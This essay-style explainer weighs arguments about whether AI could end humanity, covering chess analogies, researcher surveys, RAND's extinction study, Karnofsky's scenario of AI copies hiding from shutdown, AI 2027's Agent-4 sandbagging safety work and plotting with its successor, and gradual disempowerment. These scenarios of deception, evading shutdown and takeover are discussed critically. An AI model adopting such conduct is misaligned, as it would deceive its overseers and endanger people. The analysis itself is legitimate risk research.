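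Mathematicians call this strategy stealing. It proves that Ann has a winning first move without identifying it. People know a winning move for a few shapes. According to *Structural Results for 4 x n Chomp* (2026), Ann wins on a square bar by taking the square diagonally next to the poison, which leaves two equal arms, and then copying on one arm whatever Ben does on the other. For a bar with three rows, *Unique Winning Opening Move in Three-Row Chomp* (2026) proves that exactly one opening wins. For most larger bars, the only known method is to have a computer work through the positions. Padhi (2026), in *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, used this method, with Anthropic's model Claude writing the code, and found that a bar of 10 rows and 42 columns has three winning openings.

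Bodwin and Grossman asked whether one could find the winning move from a proof of this kind. They studied a broader family of games in which the same argument works, and proved that finding the winning move in these games is PSPACE-hard, though it may be easier in Chomp itself. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for the hardest of those. A proof of a few lines can therefore show who can win such a game, even if finding the winning move would take too long to be practical.

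The proof depends on particular features of Chomp. Somebody must have a winning strategy because the game is finite and has no draws, no luck and no hidden information. Both players have the same moves available, so Ann could have opened with Ben's reply. That would have left the same position, because any bite he could make would have included her opening nibble. Without these features the conclusion can weaken or fail. In noughts and crosses an extra mark never hurts, so a similar argument shows that the second player can't force a win. But because the game allows draws, it doesn't follow that the first player can, and good players always draw.

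Chomp is a counterexample to one general principle behind the explanatory version of the objection, that nobody can judge a claim about an outcome without knowing the steps. It doesn't make predictions about AI as certain as the proof. Unlike Chomp, a conflict between people and machines would involve luck and secrets, and it could end in many ways. The proof also assumes perfect players. If Ann were a beginner and Ben an expert, Ben would probably win, because Ann wouldn't find her winning move. Yudkowsky's prediction about Kasparov is about what real players will do, and his evidence for it is experience of chess.

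### Opposed aims and the Neanderthals

A beginner can expect to lose to a chess master because the players' aims are opposed, past games show who is stronger, the rules are fixed, and both sides start with the same pieces. Each of these conditions is less certain with AI.

Chess players' aims are opposed because one can win only if the other loses. No rule makes the aims of AI systems and people conflict in this way. If an AI system achieved all its goals, people might end up dead, powerless or better off, depending on what those goals were. The chess comparison can't show which of these would happen, so Yudkowsky and Soares need their separate argument about strange goals and scarce resources.

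In an online debate about extinction, one participant offered a thought experiment. Suppose scientists brought back the Neanderthals, engineered them to be smarter and stronger than other humans, and integrated them into society. Their numbers grow until they could clearly beat everyone else if they joined forces. The participant would still doubt that humanity was about to die out, because the Neanderthals probably wouldn't want to kill everyone, even if their values differed substantially from other people's. The participant thought that anyone predicting extinction would need to give a specific and plausible account of why it would happen, and that it was reasonable to ask the same about AI.

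Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that the ability to defeat humanity is reason enough to worry. This seems to point the other way, but a person can accept both views. It would be sensible to demand very good assurances before creating the Neanderthals, but still a mistake to forecast that they would kill everyone.

Another participant replied that the comment under discussion had mentioned taking over the world, not extinction. This participant thought an AI takeover reasonably likely but extinction unlikely even if one happened, and wouldn't much mind being ruled by Neanderthals. The participant who had proposed the thought experiment agreed with the distinction but pointed out that the original request was for an account of extinction. If a permanent takeover had a 40 percent chance of happening, and one takeover in ten led to extinction, the chance of extinction would be 4 percent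 and the chance of disempowerment with survivors 36 percent. The Neanderthal example is therefore a good reason to doubt outcome arguments that end in extinction, but a much weaker reason to doubt those that end in disempowerment, because a more capable group could come to run the world without wanting anybody dead.

The comparison may also make AI look safer than it is. Neanderthals would have their own reasons to protect air, water and farmland because they would need them as much as everyone else does, whereas an AI system needs electricity and computers. The real Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago, after modern humans had spread into their territory. Researchers still disagree about why, but few of their explanations require anyone to have intended it.

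### Records, rules and experiments

Chess players know who is stronger from the results of past games. In Yudkowsky's parable *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*, a small-town player named Humman believes that he and the town's champion both belong to the top tier. A series of games between them could show him that he is wrong. No AI system has yet fought humanity for control of the world, so people have to judge how much they can infer about such a conflict from AI results in separate contests, such as chess or programming.

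Remaining better than an AI at something would not necessarily keep people safe. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions that people can judge easily and Stockfish misjudges, but Stockfish still beats people at chess.

The rules of chess are harder to carry over. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of the book, the journalist Timothy B. Lee calls chess "a poor model" for the real world. Both players can see the whole board, and the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead. Generals and biologists lack these advantages, so they have to try things, and even the cleverest are often surprised by the results. Lee accepts that AI may soon exceed human intelligence, but he thinks progress often depends on time and resources for experiments, which more intelligence can't replace.

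Lee thinks that living things are too complex for anyone to understand fully, machines included. He finds support for this in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, where they argue that nobody, however clever, could have predicted the peacock's tail from the principles of evolution. Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and start designing new forms of life.

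Predicting a complex system is different from building or controlling something within it. Engineers build aircraft that fly through storms, even though they can't predict the path of a leaf in one. In the Understanding AI comments, a reader quoted an argument about tokamaks, machines that hold extremely hot plasma in place with magnets. The plasma is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds, but control systems correct it before it can, so speed can make up for poor prediction. Another reader thought that an AI system wouldn't need perfect foresight to wipe out humanity, only to be a lot better than people.

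Lee's point about experiments holds up better as a limit on speed. If designing a weapon takes two years of laboratory work, a superintelligence can't do it in a week, and people have two years to notice. Whether they would notice depends on how suspicious the work looked. An AI system already helping to run thousands of legitimate laboratories might not have to hide much of this work.

Lee's historical examples are less convincing. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill stayed in charge because enriching uranium and intercepting messages required governments. These cases show that brilliant people need resources, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a more intelligent party tries to take power, since neither Fermi nor Turing tried to.

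### Chess without a queen

Lee also observes that chess players start with equal forces, which is why a small difference in skill can be decisive. An AI system trying to take over the world would start far behind governments and large companies. Chess players can test how much such a lead matters by playing at odds, where the stronger player begins without one or more pieces.

The blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tried this against Stockfish. titotal is a casual player whose rating implied about one chance in 1.3 million of winning from the normal starting position. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won about nine games in ten by avoiding serious blunders and exchanging pieces at every opportunity, because an extra queen matters more when there is little else on the board. titotal won about half the games when Stockfish was missing two bishops,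 but needed about 50 games to win one when it was missing a rook.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity's chances against an AGI to an amateur's chances against a chess grandmaster, and thought the details of the fight didn't matter. titotal replies that an amateur can beat a grandmaster if the amateur starts with an extra queen.

But Stockfish looks for moves that would work against a perfect opponent, which is a poor way to trick an amateur. Volunteers have since trained versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, to play at odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of these versions started without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three of 21 match games against grandmasters at the same handicap. Kaufman's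 *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, also lost to Leela in fast games, by 14–2 when it started without a knight and by 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook. At the fastest speed, Leela drew a match with him even without its queen.

People do much better when they have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes an earlier knight-odds match in which the grandmaster Awonder Liang lost six and won none of his ten blitz games, which last a few minutes. In the four games at other speeds, he won one and lost none. Benjamin played at the slow pace of serious tournaments and was leading 4–3 with one game left, according to a forum post by Kaufman quoted in Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

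The best comparison comes from a tournament in Jerusalem in November 2025. The players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and started most games without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 rook-odds games, drew eight and lost five. Most of the players were strong amateurs, and the best was an international master, one title below grandmaster. With the same handicap in blitz, Leela had won 39 games, drawn 11 and lost nine against grandmasters from the world's top 50. The organisers of the Leela project estimated that slower play made a difference of about 600 rating points, roughly the gap between a good club player and a grandmaster. Even with the extra time, the players in Jerusalem won only when they played almost perfectly.

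In March 2026 the Leela Chess Zero project offered $300 to the first strong player to come out ahead in 30 consecutive blitz games in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. The project's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and that only Jeffery Xiong, among the best blitz players in the world, succeeded. He finished ahead 20 to 14 after trailing at the end of his first day.

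Chess therefore supports titotal's point that a large enough lead can beat superior skill, so the more intelligent side need not always win. But people have needed larger leads as engines have improved, and the lead they need depends heavily on how much time they have. Nobody knows how large a lead humanity would have in a conflict with AI, or how much time it would have to respond.

The lead could also shrink before anybody knew there was a conflict. titotal imagines a rogue system that people discover early, while it still relies on them for electricity and computers and the world's armies are united against it. One of titotal's readers objected that a hostile AGI wouldn't "politely announce itself at its weakest position." An AI system could spend years gaining money, access and trust before the conflict started, whereas Stockfish has to start the game without its queen. titotal concedes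 that secrecy, betrayal and new technology, which chess doesn't have, would all favour the more intelligent side.

Lee also argues that a person who is losing to a chess engine can run a copy of it and play the moves it recommends, which gives about an even chance of winning. He expects several companies to have models of similar ability, so people facing the best AI would have advice from the second-best. This is a strong objection if the AI advisers are reliable. Lee thinks they will be, because developers can already change a model's behaviour with instructions or further training. Yudkowsky and Soares think that nobody knows how to give any such system the right goals. If they are right, the advisers might also work against the people they advise.

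### What AI researchers expect

Some people who can't judge these arguments rely instead on what AI researchers think. In the autumn of 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the survey had four differently worded questions about the chance of extinction or similarly bad outcomes, and that the median answer was 5 percent on three of them and 10 percent on the other. None of these questions required respondents to describe how such an outcome would happen.

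A newer poll, from February 2026, produced much higher numbers. The 59 respondents, who were due to attend a summit on existential security, gave a median probability of 25 percent, and a mean of 34 percent, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The summit was for leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and related fields, many of whom work on the problem because they think the danger is large. Because of this, and because the question also covered disempowerment, the higher numbers don't show that researchers became more worried.

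Reports of such surveys often omit these distinctions. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented the 2023 result as a forecast that AI would become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity. It also quotes the survey team's warning that experts' predictions are not "a reliable guide to objective truth." Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that speculation about extinction distracts people from present harms, but it could distract them even if the 5 percent figure were exactly right.

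Sometimes it is reasonable to believe an expert who can't explain a judgement. If a dermatologist says that a mole looks wrong but can't explain why, the patient should still have it removed, because the dermatologist has seen thousands of moles and learned which ones were cancerous. AI researchers have had no such practice at predicting extinction. They are skilled at building AI systems, but that skill may not extend to forecasting how those systems will affect the world. They have not always forecast progress in their own field well, either. In 1955 the organisers of the Dartmouth summer project, which gave AI its name, hoped for significant advances within one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field, began warning in the 1960s that such hopes were far too high, and for decades he was closer to the truth.

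Experts also deserve trust when they have seen evidence that others haven't. The British officials who vouched for the cryptographic discovery in December 2026 had seen such evidence. A few of the people who worry about AI may have too, because they work with unreleased models. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put the chance of things going "really really badly" at 25 percent, according to Lee's review. But most of the thousands of researchers in the 2023 survey probably relied on public information.

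The survey's 2,778 answers are also not 2,778 independent pieces of evidence, because many respondents will have read the same books and articles. Some may have based their estimates on the chess argument, so citing the survey as further support for that argument may count it twice.

The survey is still useful to someone who had assumed that no serious researcher believes in the danger. That person should either raise a near-zero estimate of the risk or find a reason to think the researchers are making the same mistake. But because the median was 5 percent, at least half of the answers were 5 percent or lower. Most of the researchers evidently thought humanity would probably survive, so Yudkowsky and Soares cannot cite the survey in support of their "easy call."

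## Attempts to describe how AI could end humanity

Outcome arguments don't specify how AI could end humanity, but some researchers have accepted the demand for a pathway and tried to find one. One of the most careful attempts came from a sceptical team at RAND, an American research organisation that helped develop nuclear strategy during the Cold War.

### RAND's three cases

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, considered pandemics and nuclear war more tangible dangers than AI, but he proposed a study of AI's extinction risk anyway. He, Lathrop and Moon published it in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity." They thought humans were too numerous, widespread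 and adaptable for AI to kill them all.

The team counted only the death of every human being, not the collapse of society. They left motive aside and asked only whether an AI system could succeed if it tried. They then examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and climate change.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's findings on each case. AI might lead to nuclear war if a government gave it a part in launch decisions, if it deceived the people in charge, or if it took control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to end in extinction, even if an AI system launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland, so some people would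 survive and might rebuild.

The team could not rule out extinction by disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A pathogen would have to kill 99.99995 percent to leave only 4,000. The team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off, and the AI system would have to reach them in another way. It would also have to keep running as the people who maintain its power stations and data centres died.

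In the climate case, ordinary global warming would not be enough to end humanity, because people could move as far as the poles. But factories can make much more potent greenhouse gases that stay in the air for centuries. According to Vermeer, a quantity of these gases weighing less than the plastic made in a year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this case "a potential falsification of our hypothesis," but adds that it is "unclear how AI might be instrumental" in it. Whoever tried it would have to produce the gases on a huge scale without the rest of the world noticing and stopping them.

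The team used these cases to identify four requirements for an AI system to cause human extinction. It would have to aim to do so, control key physical systems such as weapons or chemical plants, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and be able to operate without human maintainers. The team concluded that an attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, but that someone might plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps unintentionally. Vermeer, who opposes shutting down AI development, concludes that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" to carry out but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

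People who cite the report as proof that AI can't cause extinction are misreading it. Three failed scenarios could not prove the team's hypothesis, because a single sound one would refute it, and only the nuclear scenario clearly failed. The team's scepticism also makes the other two results more persuasive, because sceptics are less likely to convince themselves that an unworkable pathway would work. But the climate result is mainly about what certain gases can do, so it is good evidence that killing everyone is physically possible and much weaker evidence that AI would make it likely.

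The team acknowledged that examining each threat separately could understate the danger. A disease would not need to be as lethal to end humanity if nuclear weapons then struck the places where people had survived, and a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster.

Vermeer also says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident. That is reasonable for these three, since each requires somebody to hide the preparations or hunt down survivors. But they leave out the inadvertent extinction that some people had described to Andrew Ng. AIs running an economy could cause it by taking over land and water for their own purposes. They would need to hide the effects only while people could still stop them.

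### Rotterdam, 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns for more attention to such dangers, replied a month later. It objected that the RAND team had not explained why a future AI system would limit itself to these three methods. In its view, the team had tried to predict the plans of something much smarter than they were.

Its more important objection was that people who seize power seldom do it by killing everyone. In May 1940, German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' nine million inhabitants, and the country surrendered. An AI system that took control of the world in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any method and over any length of time.

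One commenter complained that anyone who thinks RAND's list of three cases is incomplete should obviously start by offering a concrete alternative, which the Observatory had not done. The commenter also thought the Observatory had changed the question, since the RAND team had set out to study ways of causing extinction and had never claimed that a nuclear war would be tolerable. A defender answered that anyone who fully controls a population can easily kill it, because past genocides needed little technology and a ruler can order some people to kill others.

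The commenter was right about the missing alternative. A superintelligent system may well think of methods that nobody at RAND did, but this is another argument about the outcome, and people asked how it would happen. The defender's point about genocide is better, though no genocide has come close to killing everyone on Earth, and if people did the killing, something else would eventually have to kill them too.

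The Rotterdam example shows that an attacker with overwhelming force can conquer a country without killing many people. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had overrun much of the country in five days and was threatening to bomb Utrecht next. An AI system would first have to acquire the equivalent of that army. Even then, the German victory was incomplete, because the Dutch government escaped to London and Allied armies freed the country five years later. A system that ruled the whole world would face no outside armies, but it would have had to defeat or disarm them first. The Observatory therefore makes it easier to explain how an AI could kill everyone, but it does not explain how the AI could take over.

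Another commenter suggested asking doubters how many people an AI system could kill at most. Someone who answers "a million" has accepted part of a pathway to extinction, and one can then ask what would stop the number from rising.

### Taking control first

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a news explainer from September 2026, divides the danger into people using AI as a weapon and people losing control of it. It cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems can't cause a loss of control, though AI agents had already caused several smaller incidents by then. Axios explains that systems would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Unlike RAND's list, this one doesn't include an aim of killing everyone or the ability to run without people, because a system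 could take control while people were still alive to maintain it.

In Cold Takes, Karnofsky argues that AI systems might get that far without being cleverer than people. He imagines a system that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies there could be. Developing such a system takes vastly more computation than running one copy. If training it took as much as running one copy for 300 million years, the same amount could run 300 million copies for a year. Using estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, Karnofsky arrives at several hundred million copies soon after the first such system appears, which he assumes will be around 2036. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population.

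The copies could then earn money, pay for more computers and look for ways to run more copies on each one. People could still switch off the servers, so the copies would need servers that were safe from shutdown. Karnofsky suggests that they might recruit human allies to rent property, or pretend to do a company's work while using its computers for their own purposes. He expects them to behave well until they have a real chance of winning, as many revolutionaries do. People would probably get some warning, but perhaps not enough to stop an uprising.

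Besides a motive, Karnofsky assumes that the AI systems coordinate with each other. He accepts that a balance of power between companies and governments is a reasonable objection to many stories about AI, but he thinks the objection fails if AI systems share goals that conflict with people's, because rivalry between those companies and governments would no longer protect anyone. Copies of one model might well share goals, since they all had the same training. It is less obvious why models from competing companies would take the same side, and if half of them helped people, the hundreds of millions of copies would be a much smaller threat.

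In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) focus on how an AI system could come to work against the people who made it, which Karnofsky assumes. They chose to be as concrete as possible because they found most claims about the future "frustratingly vague," the phrase Ng had used about the answers he received. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a situation in assigned roles, and got comments from more than 100 people. The result is a story, with dates for its events, about an invented American company called OpenBrain. In one ending the company slows down, and in the other it keeps racing its Chinese rival.

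OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. Training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and it can reward honesty only where someone can check it. By September 2027 the company has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 has developed a drive to succeed at tasks and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules as a nuisance. It quietly sabotages some safety research and plans to make its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when copies of Agent-4 get better at some safety tasks after random noise is added to them, as if Agent-4 had been doing those tasks badly on purpose. But the evidence is circumstantial, the Chinese company is two months behind, and Agent-4 already runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity.

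In the racing ending, the company keeps going. The American and Chinese systems later strike a bargain and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which covers much of the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons, then sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. The story addresses two of the main obstacles the RAND team identified, because the drones reach isolated people and robots replace human maintainers.

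The account of Agent-4 is the best-supported part of *AI 2027*. Researchers have already caught real models cheating to get higher scores, and Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why training might reward this behaviour and why a company might ignore the warnings. They also acknowledge that they are much less sure of anything after 2026, and compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war. Vivid detail can make a story persuasive regardless of how probable it is, but it also lets critics challenge specific steps.

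*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains a similar story. A company trains a system called Sable, which develops goals that nobody there chose. Sable copies itself onto outside computers, acquires money and human helpers, and starts a pandemic. People then give AI more computers and robots because they need it to treat the sick and replace lost workers. Eventually Sable no longer needs people, and they die as it uses up the planet. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this only as an illustration, since they think the details are a "hard call." The story therefore adds little support to their main argument, and refuting it would do that argument little damage.

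### Would everyone else stand still?

Most critics of *AI 2027* doubted its dates, but Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised its ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He objected that the leading AI system gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though medicine in the same story cures cancer and ageing by 2029. He argued that if the most powerful system can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second most powerful can put sensors and air filters in people's buildings.

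Buterin estimated what such defences could do against an airborne disease. Better air quality might divide transmission by 4, early warnings to infected people by 3, and stronger immunity by 1.5, which together would divide it by 18. A person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so with all these defences the figure would be one or less, and outbreaks would tend to die out. He admitted that the defences wouldn't stop every weapon in the story. But an AI system already in a powerful position has a lot to lose, so even a fair chance that an attack would partly fail might deter it.

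Buterin says these defences work only if the leading AI system doesn't control all the police and armed forces, can't hack every country's defences at once, and hasn't persuaded people that they don't need protection. To help people resist persuasion, he wants everyone to have an AI system loyal to them. In a comment on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered that humanity never works out how to make such a system in the racing ending.

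As with Timothy Lee's AI advisers, much depends on whether developers can make the second-best system loyal. If they can, the ending of *AI 2027* looks much less likely. Buterin's objection is strongest against the speed and completeness of the AI's victory. He says less about a system that waits until it runs most of the defences itself.

### Gradual catastrophes

All these stories have a moment when AI systems strike. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this kind of danger "decisive" because an abrupt, large-scale event causes extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. The philosopher Toby Ord includes a single decisive event in his definition of an existential catastrophe.

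Kasirzadeh argues that a catastrophe could also be "accumulative." Smaller harms would build up and weaken society until some further shock caused a collapse from which it couldn't recover. These harms are familiar, and include manipulation, false information, cyberattacks, surveillance and the loss of jobs. A country might reach a point where people no longer believe official announcements, a few automated systems run the banks and the power grid, and mass unemployment has emptied the treasury. A blackout that the country would once have fixed in a week might then set off panic, bank failures and further blackouts.

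No AI system in this pathway has to be superintelligent or want anything, so Kasirzadeh avoids the question of motive, which is difficult for the decisive accounts. It is harder to explain why societies would not recover, since the harms would have to accumulate faster than people could repair them. Many countries have been through war, hyperinflation or the fall of a government and recovered within a generation or two, often with outside help. A defender of the accumulative account can reply that a worldwide collapse would leave nobody outside to help. That would slow recovery, but it doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and a collapse that people survive is not extinction.

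A 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, *Gradual Disempowerment*, describes how people could lose control without any collapse. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems did nearly all the work and the fighting, and taxes on the companies running them funded the state, companies and governments would have less reason to care what people wanted. Each step could look sensible, since a company that kept employing people would lose business to one that didn't. People might still vote, but their votes would matter less and less. The new distribution of wealth would also shape laws and culture in ways that made the change harder to reverse.

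Oil states are a partial precedent for governments that no longer need their people. A government that lives on oil revenue needs less from its citizens, and many such governments are undemocratic. But Norway, which had built strong democratic institutions before it found oil, has kept them. These cases suggest that depending on citizens helps keep a government democratic, and that good institutions can partly replace that dependence. They can't show what would happen if governments didn't need people for anything, since even oil states need soldiers and officials.

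Gradual disempowerment is easier to believe than the ending of *AI 2027* because it doesn't require a secret plan or weapons. But it explains less about how everyone would die, since people could permanently lose their influence and still live comfortably for centuries. Anyone who uses it to answer "How could AI kill everyone?" still has to explain why an economy that no longer needed people would stop feeding them or use up what they need to live.

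### A separate argument for each link

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) turn this kind of criticism into a method by dividing a pathway into links and asking for a separate argument for each one. For a sudden catastrophe, the arguments must explain how a dangerous process involving AI begins, how its effects spread, why nobody stops them, and why people can't preserve or rebuild what they need. For gradual disempowerment, they must explain how authority passes to AI systems, how people lose real influence, and how they then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Evidence for one link doesn't establish the next, so proof that an AI system could cause a worldwide blackout would not show that the blackout would kill everyone.

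The off switch illustrates Sienicki and Sienicki's method. Switching off a misbehaving system is often a good safeguard, but people must notice the problem in time, find every part of the system, and be able to do without whatever it was running. A hospital network might have full authority to shut down its AI and still hesitate because it no longer has enough staff to work without it. Sienicki and Sienicki conclude that a pathway that depends on shutdown failing must explain why the hospital had no backup, but they don't conclude that shutdown will fail.

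They are equally strict about recovery. A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years might recover in the next 50, so the delay alone doesn't show that its loss is permanent. Anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe has to say what would prevent later generations from rebuilding. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain what would happen to people who live far apart and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees.

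Their formula for the total risk keeps these parts separate. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, and let E be an existential catastrophe. Let Q be the probability of avoiding E if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that C happens in 100 of 1,000 possible futures and that people recover in 90 of those 100. Another 20 futures end in gradual disempowerment without C. Q is then 90 percent. The total risk is 3 percent, because people fail to recover from C in 10 futures and are gradually disempowered in 20. Two-thirds of that risk comes from futures with no sudden catastrophe.

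A high chance of recovery (Q) can also be misleading. Suppose a precaution prevents 62 of the 100 catastrophes, including 60 from which people would have recovered. People recover from 30 of the remaining 38, so Q falls from 90 to 79 percent. The total risk has fallen from 3 to 2.8 percent, but someone who looked only at Q would think the precaution had made the world more dangerous.

The formula is true by definition, and Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into it. It would not satisfy Tyler Cowen, who wanted a model that someone had calibrated. Nor do they try to complete a pathway. Their contribution is to make it easier to see which links other people have argued for and which they have assumed:

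| Account | Why AI would harm people | How it gains enough power | How people die or lose influence | Why they can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND report | Assumed | Lists what it would need | Argued in detail | Argued by estimating survivors |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Left aside | Mostly assumed | Argued briefly | Assumed once control is lost |
| Karnofsky in Cold Takes | Assumed | Argued in detail | Sketched | Sketched |
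| *AI 2027* | Argued in detail | Told as a story | Told briefly | Told briefly |
| Kasirzadeh | Needs no hostile AI | Needs no takeover | Argued from accumulating harms | The hardest link to establish |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Needs no hostile AI | Argued from competition | Argued for influence, less for deaths | Argued in part |

Every link has some support, but the accounts that support them describe different systems. Kokotajlo and colleagues give the best account of the motive, Karnofsky of the takeover and the RAND team of the killing. Karnofsky's systems are no cleverer than people and succeed because there are so many of them, whereas Consensus-1 is superintelligent and commands an army of robots. RAND's hypothetical system has to hide from people who could still stop it. Anyone combining these accounts would have to show that a single system, or a group of systems working together,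 could do all of this in turn.

A description of how AI could end humanity would also have to explain why other AI systems didn't prevent it. Karnofsky assumes they would join in, *AI 2027* has them make a deal, and Buterin expects some of them to defend people. To get some evidence about this, researchers could tell a model from one company to guard a simulated network, have a model from another company try to recruit it for an attack, and count how often the guard agreed to help or didn't report the offer.

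## How detail and step-by-step breakdowns change probability estimates

Each step added to a story about how AI could kill everyone makes the whole story less likely. If a story has 10 steps, and each is 90 percent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the story has a 35 percent chance of coming true. With 20 such steps, the chance is 12 percent. Yet people often find a detailed story more believable than a bare claim, so someone who asks for a step-by-step story may be persuaded by details that make it less likely.

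### Stories that sound more likely than they are

The chance that two things both happen can't be higher than the chance that one of them does. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break this rule, an error they called the conjunction fallacy. They told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared about discrimination and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students said Linda was more likely to be a feminist bank teller. That description sounds more like Linda, and the students apparently judged probability by resemblance.

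Even experts and people with money at stake can judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In one experiment, an average of 91 percent of doctors ranked a rare symptom together with a typical one as more likely than the rare symptom alone. When students could win $25 by betting on a sequence of dice rolls, 65 percent chose a sequence that contained one of the shorter options, and so could not appear without it.

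Some psychologists suspect that many people who were asked about Linda took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman tested this by changing the first option to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement," and 57 percent of students still made the error. The error becomes much rarer when people think about how many out of 100 women would fit each description.

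The forecasting experiments avoid the problem of wording because each person saw only one version of the event. In April 1982, 245 students estimated the chance of a flood the next year that would drown more than 1,000 people. Half were asked about a flood somewhere in North America, and their average estimate was 2.2 percent. The other half were asked about an earthquake in California causing such a flood, and their average was 3.1 percent. That July, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, took a similar test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Those asked about a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union gave it 0.14 percent on average. Those asked about both a Russian invasion of Poland and a break in relations gave 0.47 percent.

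These averages can't all be right, but the experiment doesn't show which are wrong. Perhaps the story about Poland made a break in relations seem too likely. Or perhaps the analysts who read no story didn't think of Poland and gave too low a figure. In that case the other group learned something from the story, and should have concluded that a break in relations from any cause was even more likely than the story. A pathway can also inform people by reminding them of a cause they had overlooked, but it misleads them if they then give that pathway a higher probability than they would give the outcome.

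In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the lesson to predictions about technology by asking readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. The question also applies to the story of Sable that he and Nate Soares later wrote, though they offer it only as an illustration. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible, but warned against using them as the main way to judge how likely it is.

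### Causes missing from the list

People make the opposite error when they judge what a list leaves out. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine trouble and vandalism, plus one for "all other problems." People who saw the full diagram put about 8 percent of failures under the last branch.

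Another group saw a diagram that left out the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. The category "all other problems" now had to cover those failures and should have risen to about 47 percent, but the group gave it only 14 percent. When the psychologists instead removed the battery, the fuel system and other engine trouble, the category should have risen to about 61 percent but reached only 23 percent. Professional mechanics also gave too little weight to what was missing.

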